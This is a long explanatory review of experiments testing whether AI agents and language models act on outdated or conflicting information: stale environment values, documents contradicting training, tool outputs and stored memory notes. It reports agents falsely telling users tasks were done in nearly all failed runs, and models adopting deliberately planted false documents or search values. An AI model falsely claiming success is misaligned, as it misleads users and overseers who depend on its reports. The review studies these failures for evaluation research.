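# Tests that change an AI agent's environment to reveal reliance on outdated information

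## What these tests do and which assumptions they expose

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using software, such as by opening pages, querying databases, editing files and submitting forms. It often acts on facts it collected earlier in the task. Researchers have begun to test what happens when such a fact stops being true before the agent acts on it. They change a price, a file, a record or a tool's rules, and design the task so that an agent acting on the old information gets the wrong result.

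Suppose an agent approves insurance claims under a policy that limits reimbursement to $1,000 (the figures are invented). A customer claims $900 and bears the first $100, so the right payment is $800. While the agent fills in the form, the insurer lowers the limit to $600, which becomes the right payment. Nobody tells the agent, though the policy page now shows the new limit. The agent approves $800 and reports that it has settled the claim. In a version of this task in *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 applied the old limit in 9 of 10 runs. Agents also often reported success wrongly in the tests in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which renamed a calendar field and made similar changes to other small services. Where the documentation was complete, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

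In the claim example, the limit now in the insurer's database is part of the *environment state*, what is actually true in the system the agent works in. What the agent saw on the policy page is an *observation* of that state at one moment. The agent got it through a *tool call*, a structured request that the model writes and a program executes, with the reply added to the model's input. An *episode* is one run of one agent on one task, from the request to the final action or report. The $1,000 limit is *stale* because it was correct when the agent learned it but no longer is. The agent treated it as a *cached assumption* by using it without checking it again. As Kadu and colleagues point out, if the limit changes before the agent first opens the page, nothing the agent has seen is stale.

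The insurer's edit was a *silent change*, one that no one announced but that checking would have revealed. In Xu and colleagues' services, even the reply doesn't reveal the change, because a request in the outdated form gets the same acknowledgement as a correct one, with no error message.

An agent can look again before acting (a *re-check*) or inspect the stored result afterwards (a *read-back*), and the two catch different mistakes. A read-back is enough to reveal that a calendar event has no participants. On the insurance claim, it would show the $800 payment the agent intended, so the agent would miss the error unless it also reopened the policy.

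### Where an assumption can sit

Some assumptions are in the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the agent runs. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge*. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which code-writing models call library functions that the maintainers have since deprecated, and their own runs contain an example. When agents had no earlier task to draw on and the documentation didn't specify how months were numbered, they succeeded in every run where the service counted January as month 1, and in 40% of runs where it counted January as month 0. Experimenters cannot change what a model learned in training, so they expose such an assumption by contradicting it, with a document in the prompt or a tool whose current rules differ from the ones the model learned.

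Other assumptions come from earlier in the same conversation, such as from a page the agent opened ten steps ago or a tool call that worked for the previous request. That text stays in the model's input even after the underlying data or tool changes. Tests expose reliance on it by changing a record in the middle of a task or changing a tool between two requests.

Agents also keep notes for later sessions. Xu and colleagues test a memory file that the agent writes and gets back at the start of a new session, individual entries retrieved from such notes by search, and *skills*, which are scripts the agent has written and can reuse. To expose a stale note, experimenters change the environment between sessions but leave the note unchanged. Skills are probably the hardest case, because the agent can run a script without rereading the line of code that contains the outdated assumption.

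An agent may also keep using a value it calculated from a fact that has since changed. The claims agent may have worked out "$800" early on and carried only that figure forward. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a sequence error when an input changes and the agent does not recompute the value that depended on it. They write conversations in which one figure explicitly follows from another, such as the number of outside annotators a research project needs given the number it already has. They then revise the input and ask a question whose answer depends on the recalculated figure. Asking only for the input would miss the error, because an agent can correctly state that the limit is $600 and still submit the $800 it calculated before.

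Several of these assumptions could explain the same wrong action. An agent that writes an outdated field name could be copying its own earlier call, or following a convention from training that happens to match the old name. Xu and colleagues distinguish these explanations by running the same final task without the earlier one. If the error still appears, it cannot have come from the conversation.

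### Why a fixed environment cannot show the difference

Suppose two agents each handle an $800 claim. One reopens the policy page before approving it, and the other relies on what it read earlier. If the limit is still $1,000, both approve the claim and pass. The second agent makes one fewer tool call, so a benchmark that also counts time or cost will rank it higher.

Let *p* be the probability that the value changes between reading and acting in a way that alters the right answer. If neither agent makes other mistakes, the one that re-checks is always right, and the one that relies on memory is right in a fraction 1 − *p* of episodes. Their accuracy differs by *p*, which is zero in a fixed environment, so adding more tasks of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

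In Xu and colleagues' runs where the tool had not changed since the agent's earlier task, every agent succeeded, although at most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write. Success rates alone would not reveal that so few of them checked first. Skipping the search was not a mistake in those runs, since the old usage still worked and checking requires extra model calls.

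Logs from a fixed environment record which agents looked up a value, and that count is useful. But they don't show whether an agent would have acted on a different value, since it may look the value up out of routine and ignore the result. Testing this requires a value that differs from the one the agent remembers.

The change also has to alter the correct answer. If the insurer lowers the limit from $1,000 to $850, the correct payment is still $800, so an agent using the old limit passes, just as it would if the limit had not changed.

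### Three failures that look alike

Once the limit has dropped to $600, a wrong payment alone is little evidence of what caused the error. The agent may never have seen the new limit, may have seen it and not used it, or may be unable to process claims at all. These problems need different fixes. Displaying the new limit can help an agent that did not look for it, but not one that already has it in its prompt.

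Kadu and colleagues point out that nobody told the agent about the update in their tests, so a failure to reopen the page is not evidence that the agent disregarded a change it knew about. The agent may also have reopened the page without the test software passing it on to the model. Kadu and colleagues therefore record separately that the application served a page and that the model received it, though neither record shows that the model understood it. If the model never received the information the experiment was meant to provide, they treat the run as invalid and do not count it against the agent.

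An agent can see a new value and still not use it. In one run from Xu and colleagues' experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current tool definition no longer listed a field called duration_minutes, but reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Fan and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They used a version of LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, that places every necessary fact in the prompt, so no failure can come from a missing fact. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Language-model judges from two model families attributed 16 of the 36 (44%) to *state drift*, the team's term for answering from a stale or incomplete version of information in the prompt. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 60%. Human annotators attributed fewer failures to drift than the judges did,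 so 44% is best read as an upper estimate. The share also depends heavily on the task. In a set of travel-planning failures that the same team labelled, drift accounted for 19% and misunderstanding for 46.5%.

Inability is the easiest of the three to rule out. Experimenters run the same task with no relevant change (the *unchanged control*) and see whether the agent can do it. Kadu and colleagues add a variant in which an unrelated record changes at the same point in the task. This shows whether the act of changing a record disrupts the agent even when the correct answer stays the same.

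The specific wrong answer also helps identify the cause of a failure. A payment of $800 suggests that the agent used the old limit, while a payment of $500 suggests some other error. Fan and colleagues therefore score each answer as current, superseded or otherwise wrong. This lets them measure *stale-value reliance*, the share of cases in which the agent acts on the outdated value, separately from the overall failure rate. Even so, an agent might reach $800 by starting from the right limit and making an arithmetic mistake. When Fan and colleagues use hand-written rules to label failures, they count a failure as a reasoning error only if the transcript shows the model using the current value and then making a mistake.

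### Precedents in animal learning and reinforcement learning

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A hungry rat pressing a lever for food looks purposeful even if the pressing has become automatic. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever's food in one group and to the other food in a control group. During the test, the lever delivered nothing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that this procedure, known as extinction, keeps the animals from learning anything new during the test. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls, so the food's new value had changed their behavior. Later tests confirmed that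 the two aversions were about equally strong. After extensive training, however, rats can keep pressing for a devalued reward, as de Wit and colleagues describe. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that such a rat would reject the pellet if someone offered it. This effect of overtraining is less well established in people, and de Wit and colleagues failed to produce it in five attempts.

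van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, carried the design over to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, and the experiment runs in three phases:

- The agent trains in the whole environment. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most positions it should head for T1.
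- The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts close to T1, behind a one-way passage, and experiences nothing except that small area and its new reward.
- The agent trains in the whole environment again, and the experimenters check at intervals whether it heads for T2 from a starting point in the middle.

An agent that plans with a model of its environment should head for T2 from the first check, even though it has not revisited the middle since the change. The score is a regret, Σ(1 − *f*ᵢ)·Δ, where *f*ᵢ is the share of trial runs that reach T2 at the *i*-th check and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. The ideal score is zero.

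Results on a small grid support the case against testing only in fixed environments. van Seijen and colleagues compared Sarsa(λ), which learns the value of each action directly from experience, with a planning method handicapped by irrelevant features in its input. When both learned the second task from scratch, their regrets were close, at about 30,000 and 33,000. After the three-phase procedure, Sarsa(λ)'s regret was about 15,000 and the planner's was zero. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes learning of Sarsa's kind as caching values in a look-up table, which takes little computation but cannot respond to a change until the agent has experienced its consequences.

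Having a model of the environment did not guarantee that an agent would adapt when the environment changed. On a simple car-and-hill task, MuZero, a planning system with record results on Atari games, had a best regret of about 2,200, lower than Sarsa(λ)'s 7,300 but still well above zero. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the procedure and tested three closely related planning methods that performed alike before the change, but only one adapted to it. As a formal control, they assess whether a method adapts only if it can reach near-optimal performance before the change.

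These experiments only partly match the claims agent's situation. The rats experienced the aversion, and the LoCA agent starts its second phase right beside the new reward and cannot leave without reaching it. Both experiments ensure that the subject encounters the change, then test whether its behaviour changes too. They therefore correspond to the case where the claims agent sees a new value but doesn't use it. When an insurance policy changes silently, the agent can also fail earlier, by not opening the page that contains the new limit.

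## Experiments that contradict what a model learned in training

In a *knowledge-conflict* experiment, researchers show a model a document that contradicts something it learned in training, to test whether it will change its answer. In the usual version, they first ask a question without a document to record what the model answers from its weights alone. Then they ask it again with a passage that contradicts that answer, and count how often the model keeps its original answer, gives the passage's answer, or gives neither.

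Researchers have reported both that models keep their memorised answers when a document contradicts them and that models accept almost any document. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the contradicting passage, whether the model's original answer was right, and what instructions they gave the model.

### Entity substitution and the memorisation ratio

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used a method called *entity substitution*, which later teams built on or disputed. The method starts with a question whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. A program then replaces every mention of that answer in the supporting passage with a different answer. For a question about whom the United States fought in World War I, the altered passage says that the country declared war on Taiwan in April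 1917. A model that answers "Taiwan" has used the passage. If it answers "Germany", the answer probably came from its weights, because the passage no longer mentions Germany.

Longpre and colleagues ran the test on T5, a language model that they had trained further on Natural Questions, a large set of questions with supporting passages. Their procedure differed from the usual one in that they took no answer without a document. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, then compared its answers after the substitution. Their score is the *memorisation ratio*:

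M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model gives the original answer on 20 questions out of 100, the substitute on 50 and something else on 30 (invented figures). The ratio p_o / (p_o + p_s) is then 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29%. Because the ratio excludes other answers, a model with 10 original answers, 25 substitutes and 65 others also gets 29%, although it is wrong on 75 questions instead of 50.

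The T5 model rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a second model, trained on questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%. Larger models did worse, and on questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

These rates are a poor guide to other models, partly because of how the team trained T5. Each training question came with a passage retrieved by a search system, and some passages did not contain the answer. The ratio was higher when retrieval was worse, so the model had apparently learned to answer without using the passage. When the team added altered passages to the training data, the ratio for answers seen in training fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

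A low ratio can also mean that the model doesn't know the original answer and so can't fall back on it. Where the answer had not appeared in the training set, the ratio was only 1.5% even before the extra training. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for the measure in general, because the questions with the lowest ratios include some that the model may never have been able to answer.

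### Coherent passages and mixed evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that entity substitution made models appear resistant to contradictory evidence. For example, replacing Washington, D.C. with London produces a passage that describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. Given this passage, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", as a sensible human reader might.

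So they had ChatGPT write the contradicting passage from scratch. The steps were as follows:

- The model under test answers a question without documents and writes background text that supports its answer.
- The experimenters pick a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT makes up a passage in support of it. One such passage makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France and puts the royal palace there.
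- A separate model checks that each text really supports its answer.
- The model under test answers again with its own background text in the prompt. If it now changes its answer, the experimenters discard the question, because the belief was not firm.

The model then chose between its remembered answer, the contradicting one and "uncertain". On PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places, the memorisation ratio with two contradicting passages and none supporting the remembered answer was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. It ranged from 1.7% to 4.6% for five open models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Vicuna families. The same models kept their remembered answers far more often when the contradicting passages were built by entity substitution.

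The ratios rose sharply when one of the two passages supported the model's own answer, to 43.0% for ChatGPT, 65.4% for GPT-4 and 56.8% for PaLM 2. Xie and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. That interpretation is doubtful for ChatGPT, whose ratio is below the 50% expected of a model with no preference. The preference is clearer for GPT-4, which kept its answer in 50.3% of the cases where it chose a side, even when two passages contradicted the answer and only one supported it.

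Models that kept their remembered answer were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong without documents, and Xie and colleagues kept those questions in the experiment. For some of them, the contradicting passage gave the correct answer.

### Separating right documents from wrong ones

When an agent relies on outdated knowledge, its memory is wrong and the document it is given is correct. Most of the early experiments tested the reverse case, in which the document was false and the model's memory was correct. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both cases in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a text that answers it, and made altered copies of the texts, for example by multiplying the number in a text by factors between 0.1 and 10.

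When the document was wrong and the model had known the right answer, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 60.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 62.6%. The paper's headline finding of "over 60%" applies to these two models. Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer in 31.3% of cases, and Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 fell in between. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, the six models behaved similarly, taking the document's answer in 79% to 90% of cases and keeping their own in only 4% to 7%.

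In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 and two models from the French company Mistral questions from six datasets. They discarded the questions that the model answered correctly unaided and supplied the genuine passage for the rest. In one example, the model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage it was cholera. Given the passage, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases on average, and Mistral's Mixtral in 2.2%. The highest rate on any dataset was 6.2%.

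These models still dropped the old answer for a new wrong one in about 21% of cases. The count of retained answers includes only exact repetitions of the earlier answer, so reworded versions are counted with the other errors.

The table puts the experiments on one scale. The last three rows apply the memorisation ratio to shares that the later teams published.

| Experiment | Evidence in the prompt | Memorisation ratio |
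|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, T5 | Substituted name; answer seen in training | 27% |
| Longpre and colleagues, T5 | Substituted name; answer not seen in training | 1.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, eight models of 2023 | Two coherent passages against the model's answer | 2–16% |
| Xie and colleagues, eight models of 2023 | One passage for it, one against | 43–65% |
| Wu and colleagues, six models of 2024 | Wrong document, model had been right | 27–65% |
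| Wu and colleagues, six models of 2024 | Right document, model had been wrong | 4–8% |
| Kortukov and colleagues, Llama 2 and Mixtral | Genuine passage, model had been wrong | 2–3% |

### Why the findings seem to clash

Whether a model follows a document that contradicts its training depends partly on how plausible the document is. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. Without a document, it answered 20 mg, while the reference text gives 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when given a document altered to that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the altered dose was 300 mg. Across their data, models followed a document less often the further its value was from the true one. Longpre and colleagues found a similar effect in T5, an older and weaker model. When they replaced a number or date with a person or place, which made the sentence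 nonsensical, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

When a fact changes in the world, the new version is usually believable. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) made entity substitution more realistic by drawing replacements from real alternative answers to the same question, instead of from any name of the same broad type. A model can reasonably reject an implausible edit, so a test full of such edits will overstate how often models ignore genuine updates.

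The number of documents also mattered, and its effect differed between models. When Wu and colleagues added four documents on similar subjects to the original one, GPT-4o followed a wrong document less often (38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%), while its use of correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus followed wrong documents slightly less often (23.7% instead of 28.7%) and correct ones much less often (77.8% instead of 90.1%). The order of passages affected some of the 2023 models. PaLM 2's memorisation ratio was 38.6% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 72.2% when the contradicting passage did, whereas GPT-4's hardly changed.

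Mentioning a model's old answer in a passage can be enough to make the model repeat it. Kortukov and colleagues give the example of a question about who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model still answered "Beyoncé", as it had before reading the passage. To test whether the mention was the cause, they appended the model's earlier wrong answer to the passage under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama 2 then kept that answer in 12.5% of cases, up from 1.4%. An agent's prompt often contains the old value, in a stored note or an earlier tool reply, alongside the new one, so results with mixed evidence are probably closer to an agent's situation than results with a single document.

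Kortukov and colleagues attribute their low rates to the use of genuine documents, and conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved information is not a significant practical problem. That is plausible for the cases they tested, but their design changes two things at once, using real passages and only questions that the model got wrong. A model is likely to be less sure of its wrong answers, and models that are less sure are more likely to follow a document that contradicts them. In ClashEval, each ten-percentage-point rise in the probability that a model assigned to its own answer lowered its chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

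A model may handle outdated facts differently from ordinary errors, because it can be confident of facts that were once true and that its training data may have repeated thousands of times. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's memorisation ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects when it had a passage for each side. Neither ClashEval nor the study with real documents singles out answers that used to be correct. ClashEval's closest test is a set of questions on news from March 2024, which GPT-4o answered correctly 8.8% of the time without the article and 97.1% with it. But the answers are mostly figures the model had never learned, such as the points a player scored in a game, so there was little old knowledge for the article to displace.

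### The same model under different instructions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict fixed and varied the task. Most earlier work had only asked the model to answer questions about a passage, where following the passage counts as correct. They thought this had hidden much of the variation.

Their material came from questions with at least two defensible answers. They took an answer to be the model's own belief only if the model gave it consistently across reworded prompts and rejected the alternative. For each question they prepared a passage that agreed with the belief, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder from an asteroid, for instance, the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible rival explanation and a dance party is an absurd one. The model then had one of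 five jobs:

- copy out the sentence in the passage that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from its own knowledge alone and treat the passage as a distraction
- report both the passage's answer and its own
- answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to trust, where the ideal response presents both answers

Researchers tested five open models and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Contradicting what the models had learned in training made little difference to their performance on the copying task, but it lowered every model's score on the other four tasks.

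GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on its own knowledge when told to use only the passage, and on the passage when told to use only its own knowledge. Under passage-only instructions, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge, the widest gap of the six models. Under knowledge-only instructions, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed, 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A team that ran only one of these tasks could miss the other failure.

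This result resolves much of the dispute. A model's tendency to keep to what it learned in training varies, so no single number can capture it. The result also complicates the explanation based on plausibility. Plausible passages pulled models away from their own knowledge more than absurd ones did, but in tasks that required using the passage, the models showed no strong preference for the more plausible text. Repeating the contradicting passage several times made models rely on it about as much as adding a careful explanation did, which suggests that the amount of text alone has some effect.

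The GPT-5.2 figures generalise only to a limited extent. GPT-4o wrote the absurd passages, only one of the six models was a leading commercial one, and in these questions a plausible contradicting passage was itself defensible. The filter also selects firm beliefs, so the scores apply to hard cases, not to the average question.

A document can keep a model from using what it knows even when the two don't conflict, and different instructions can undo much of the effect. In an earlier study, *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Sitao Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that a model knew a fact, such as that the Earth is spherical. They then gave it a document containing a new fact, such as that a character called Z-man was born on Earth, and asked a question that required both, such as the shape of the planet Z-man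 was born on. In a set of biology questions about invented organisms, adding the document raised the rate of "unknown" answers from 36% to 60% for GPT-4o and from 24% to 63% for Llama 3.1 70B. Of six models, only OpenAI's o1-preview answered "unknown" less often with the document. When the instructions stressed that the document was insufficient and that the models should use their own knowledge, the rates fell to 27% for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

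Whether a model relies on memory also depends on the task when the contradicting information is in a table. In a test described in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), experimenters overwrite one or two cells of a real table with values that conflict with common knowledge, such as a country's population. They then sort each answer by whether it matches the table, the real-world value or neither. Models did not fall back on memory when they only had to look up a cell. Failures appeared when they had to judge a claim that compared entries, most persistently when the claim involved populations. Each version of the test had only 20 scored claims, so the results are better evidence of where failures occur than of how often.

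### Conflicts between memory and a tool's output

An agent usually gets its facts from a tool call, and the tool may be a search engine, a calculator or a program the agent writes and runs. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jiali Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) measured how often a model's answer with tools differs from its answer without them. They asked each model standard exam, mathematics and science questions twice, once with instructions to use only its memory and once with instructions to use only tools, and planted no false information.

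The two answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o, 15.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 15.5% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The rates for other models were much higher, up to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 adapted for tool use. The team reports an average of 49.8% across all test cases, although the seven models' overall rates average about 40%. Mathematics and science produced the most conflicts.

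When GPT-4o's remembered and tool-based answers conflicted, the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the remembered answer on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. For QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the remembered answer was right on 33.4% and the tool-based answer on 5.6%. One likely reason is that models misuse tools, for instance by passing the wrong arguments, which Jiali Cheng and colleagues list among the causes of conflict. They also report that models sometimes put memory first despite being trained to use tools, and that neither warning prompts nor additional retrieved documents reliably resolved the conflicts. Most of the questions have answers that do not change over time, so the experiment is mainly about miscalculation and does not show how often models rely on outdated facts.

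Experiments from 2026 test the conflict in a working agent. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, an agent searches a Wikipedia-like collection, opens pages and decides when to answer. Every condition uses the same prompt, tools and step limit. Only the text returned by tool calls differs, so any change in performance must come from that text. This extends the knowledge-conflict design because a misleading page can also misdirect the agent's later searches.

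*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) covers web search, a second language model that writes summaries, and a program that executes code for mathematics problems. In the search task, agents choose their own queries, and GPT-5.6-Luna rewrites the results to include a false value that fits naturally into the text. The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the false value ends up in the agent's answer. The *override rate* is the same share among questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. This restriction addresses the weakness of the memorisation ratio by excluding questions that the model could not already answer correctly.

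A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judges whether each search answer has adopted the false value. Sun and colleagues' results are a reason to check such judges against human labels. When they had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference, its agreement with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) was lower than the agreement between human annotators (0.90). A judge's own parametric knowledge can make it misgrade answers that conflict with that knowledge. In one case, the supplied passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model's answer repeated this advice and agreed with the reference answer, which said only that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

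When a single believable document corrected a wrong answer, models from 2023 and 2024 kept the old answer only 0.1% to about 7% of the time. GPT-5.2's results show that the conflict between training and new information still affects newer models, but those tests deliberately used firm beliefs and specific instructions, so they don't show whether that low rate has risen or fallen. In the 2024 figures, false but plausible documents were the larger danger, since models adopted the false answer 31% to 63% of the time.

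### When following the document is the right policy

Whether a model should follow a document depends on how often documents of that kind are right. Suppose that a document contradicts a model's memory, that exactly one of the two is correct, and that the document is the correct one with probability *q*. A model that always copied the document would then be right with probability *q*. In ClashEval, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 90.3% of cases where the document was right and in 32.7% of cases where its own memory was, so its accuracy would be

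0.903*q* + 0.327(1 − *q*).

GPT-4o would do better to copy the document every time than to use its own judgement when *q* is above about 0.77. For Claude Opus, which resisted false documents better, the threshold is about 0.86.

A shop's database is almost always right about the shop's current prices, so an agent that reads a price there should use it. A random web page may be far too unreliable to justify the same trust, and even a project's own instruction file can be out of date with its code. Wu and colleagues built their dataset with far more errors than real documents contain, and they caution that their rates do not describe ordinary use. A high rate of following documents can be good or bad depending on the source, so an experiment that supplies only false documents cannot distinguish an agent that trusts reliable sources from one that trusts any document.

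### Using evidence and looking for it

In nearly all of these experiments, the contradicting text is already in the prompt when the model answers, so they measure how a model uses evidence it has. In the insurance claim example, this is like an agent having the new $600 limit on its screen. The low rates of keeping a wrong answer suggest that most models would use the new limit, but the experiments don't show whether the agent would have reopened the policy page to find it.

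The search agents of 2026 come closer, because they have to issue a query before they see anything. But adoption and override rates measure only what an agent does with a false value after the tool returns it. An agent that answers from memory without searching never adopts the false value, so it looks resistant to bad evidence. The same habit would leave it with an outdated answer if the search results contained a genuine update. To distinguish resistance to bad evidence from a failure to search, experimenters need to record whether the agent searched and include questions for which the current value is correct and the remembered one is wrong.

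## Experiments that set a stored note against current evidence

A memory system stores notes, such as a user's usual airline or the layout of a building, and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt in later conversations. To test how far agents rely on these notes, researchers leave an old note in memory and supply newer information that contradicts it, whether in the same prompt, in a later conversation or in the agent's current view of its surroundings. The model receives both versions as text or images, whereas in a knowledge-conflict experiment one version is in the model's weights.

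### A stale note beside the current value

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, wrote 300 short scenarios in two suites. In the Safety suite, the prompt always contains the right answer. For example, the model has to book a meeting room, and a calendar entry gives Room B. The stored memory is empty, agrees with the calendar, names Room A, or lists both rooms. In the Benefit suite, the calendar entry is missing, so the model cannot answer without the memory. The model always chooses among three options. The researchers average the scores over different orders of the options so that a preference for one position does not affect the result.

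They use two measures:

reliance = P(*â* = *a*_stale)

Δ_mem = accuracy with the memory − accuracy with no memory

Here *â* is the model's action and *a*_stale is the action that the old value calls for. The first measure is the stale-value reliance defined earlier. The second shows whether the model would have done better with no memory. A model that would otherwise have guessed can rely heavily on the old value and still lose little accuracy.

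Hu and Ramachandran tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the Safety suite, the smallest model followed a plain stale note in 19% of cases, and its accuracy was 18 percentage points lower with the note than with no memory. The other three models almost never followed the note.

In the Benefit suite, reliance was between 92% and 100% for all four models. This is weak evidence for Hu and Ramachandran's claim of over-trust, because following the note is sensible when the prompt offers three options and no current value. The version with both values in memory is more informative. In that version, the two smaller models chose the old value half the time, and the two larger ones chose it at most 1% of the time.

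The larger models did much worse when the experimenters made the stale note look more credible, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. Over four levels of increasing credibility, the 8B model's reliance on the note was 0%, 2%, 94% and 100%. At the highest level it was wrong every time, although it had been right every time without the note. The 0.6B model's reliance rose only from 19% to 63%.

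### Which features of a note mislead models

To find out which features of the item mattered, Hu and Ramachandran varied four independently, making 16 versions of each Safety scenario. They kept or removed a heading that marked the item as notes, dated the item earlier or later than the current entry, gave it a plain or an official-sounding source, and put it last or first. The effect of a feature is the average reliance over the eight versions that have it, minus the average over the eight that don't. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

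| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Later date than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A later date on the note misled the two larger models far more than the two smaller ones, with a difference of 33 points (95% confidence interval 31 to 36). A date one day later was enough to produce this effect, and a longer gap added little. The larger models were also better at reading the dates in a separate check, so they probably followed the note because they had understood its date. Restoring the heading removed the jump in reliance on the note. The date had a similarly large effect in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the smallest Llama model did not share the smallest Qwen model's preference for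 a note that came first.

Whether following the later-dated note is a mistake is debatable. The experimenters know the note is out of date, but everything the model can see suggests it is the more recent of the two. Under the scoring, the model should trust a calendar entry over a later-dated note, but a careful human assistant might disagree or ask. An ordinary stale note would have an earlier date, and the larger models handled plain notes well. The result matters most for memory systems that could put a new date on an old fact, for example by saving it again when they summarise their notes.

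The problem also occurs with documents. The 0.6B model followed a wrong item in 31% of cases when it appeared as a stored memory and in 62% when the same item appeared as a document. The 8B model followed it in 2% to 3% of cases either way. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not help in the Benefit suite, where reliance stayed at 100% for the 8B model and rose from 92% to 99% for the 0.6B model.

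Two changes to the prompt did help. With the old and current items side by side and unlabelled, the four models were right in 37% to 49% of cases. Labelling each item with its source and date raised accuracy to 79%, 72%, 90% and 95%, in order from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the old item before the model saw it raised accuracy to 95% for the smallest model and 100% for the rest. A perfect filter would achieve the same result, but something else has to identify the old item. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the old item.

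These numbers come from models much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and it is unclear whether a later date would still have this effect on a much larger model. The calendar "tool" is also only a line of text in the prompt. The model never calls it, so it cannot check a suspicious note.

### A map that marks a lethal cell as safe

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested larger models on a task with many steps: FrozenLake, a simple game in which the agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of ice and dies if it steps into a hole. The agent started with 64 notes, one for each cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". They then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. In their primary condition, the changes were clustered and made about 14% of the notes wrong. At every step, the prompt also contained the whole current grid, so the agent could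 see each new hole.

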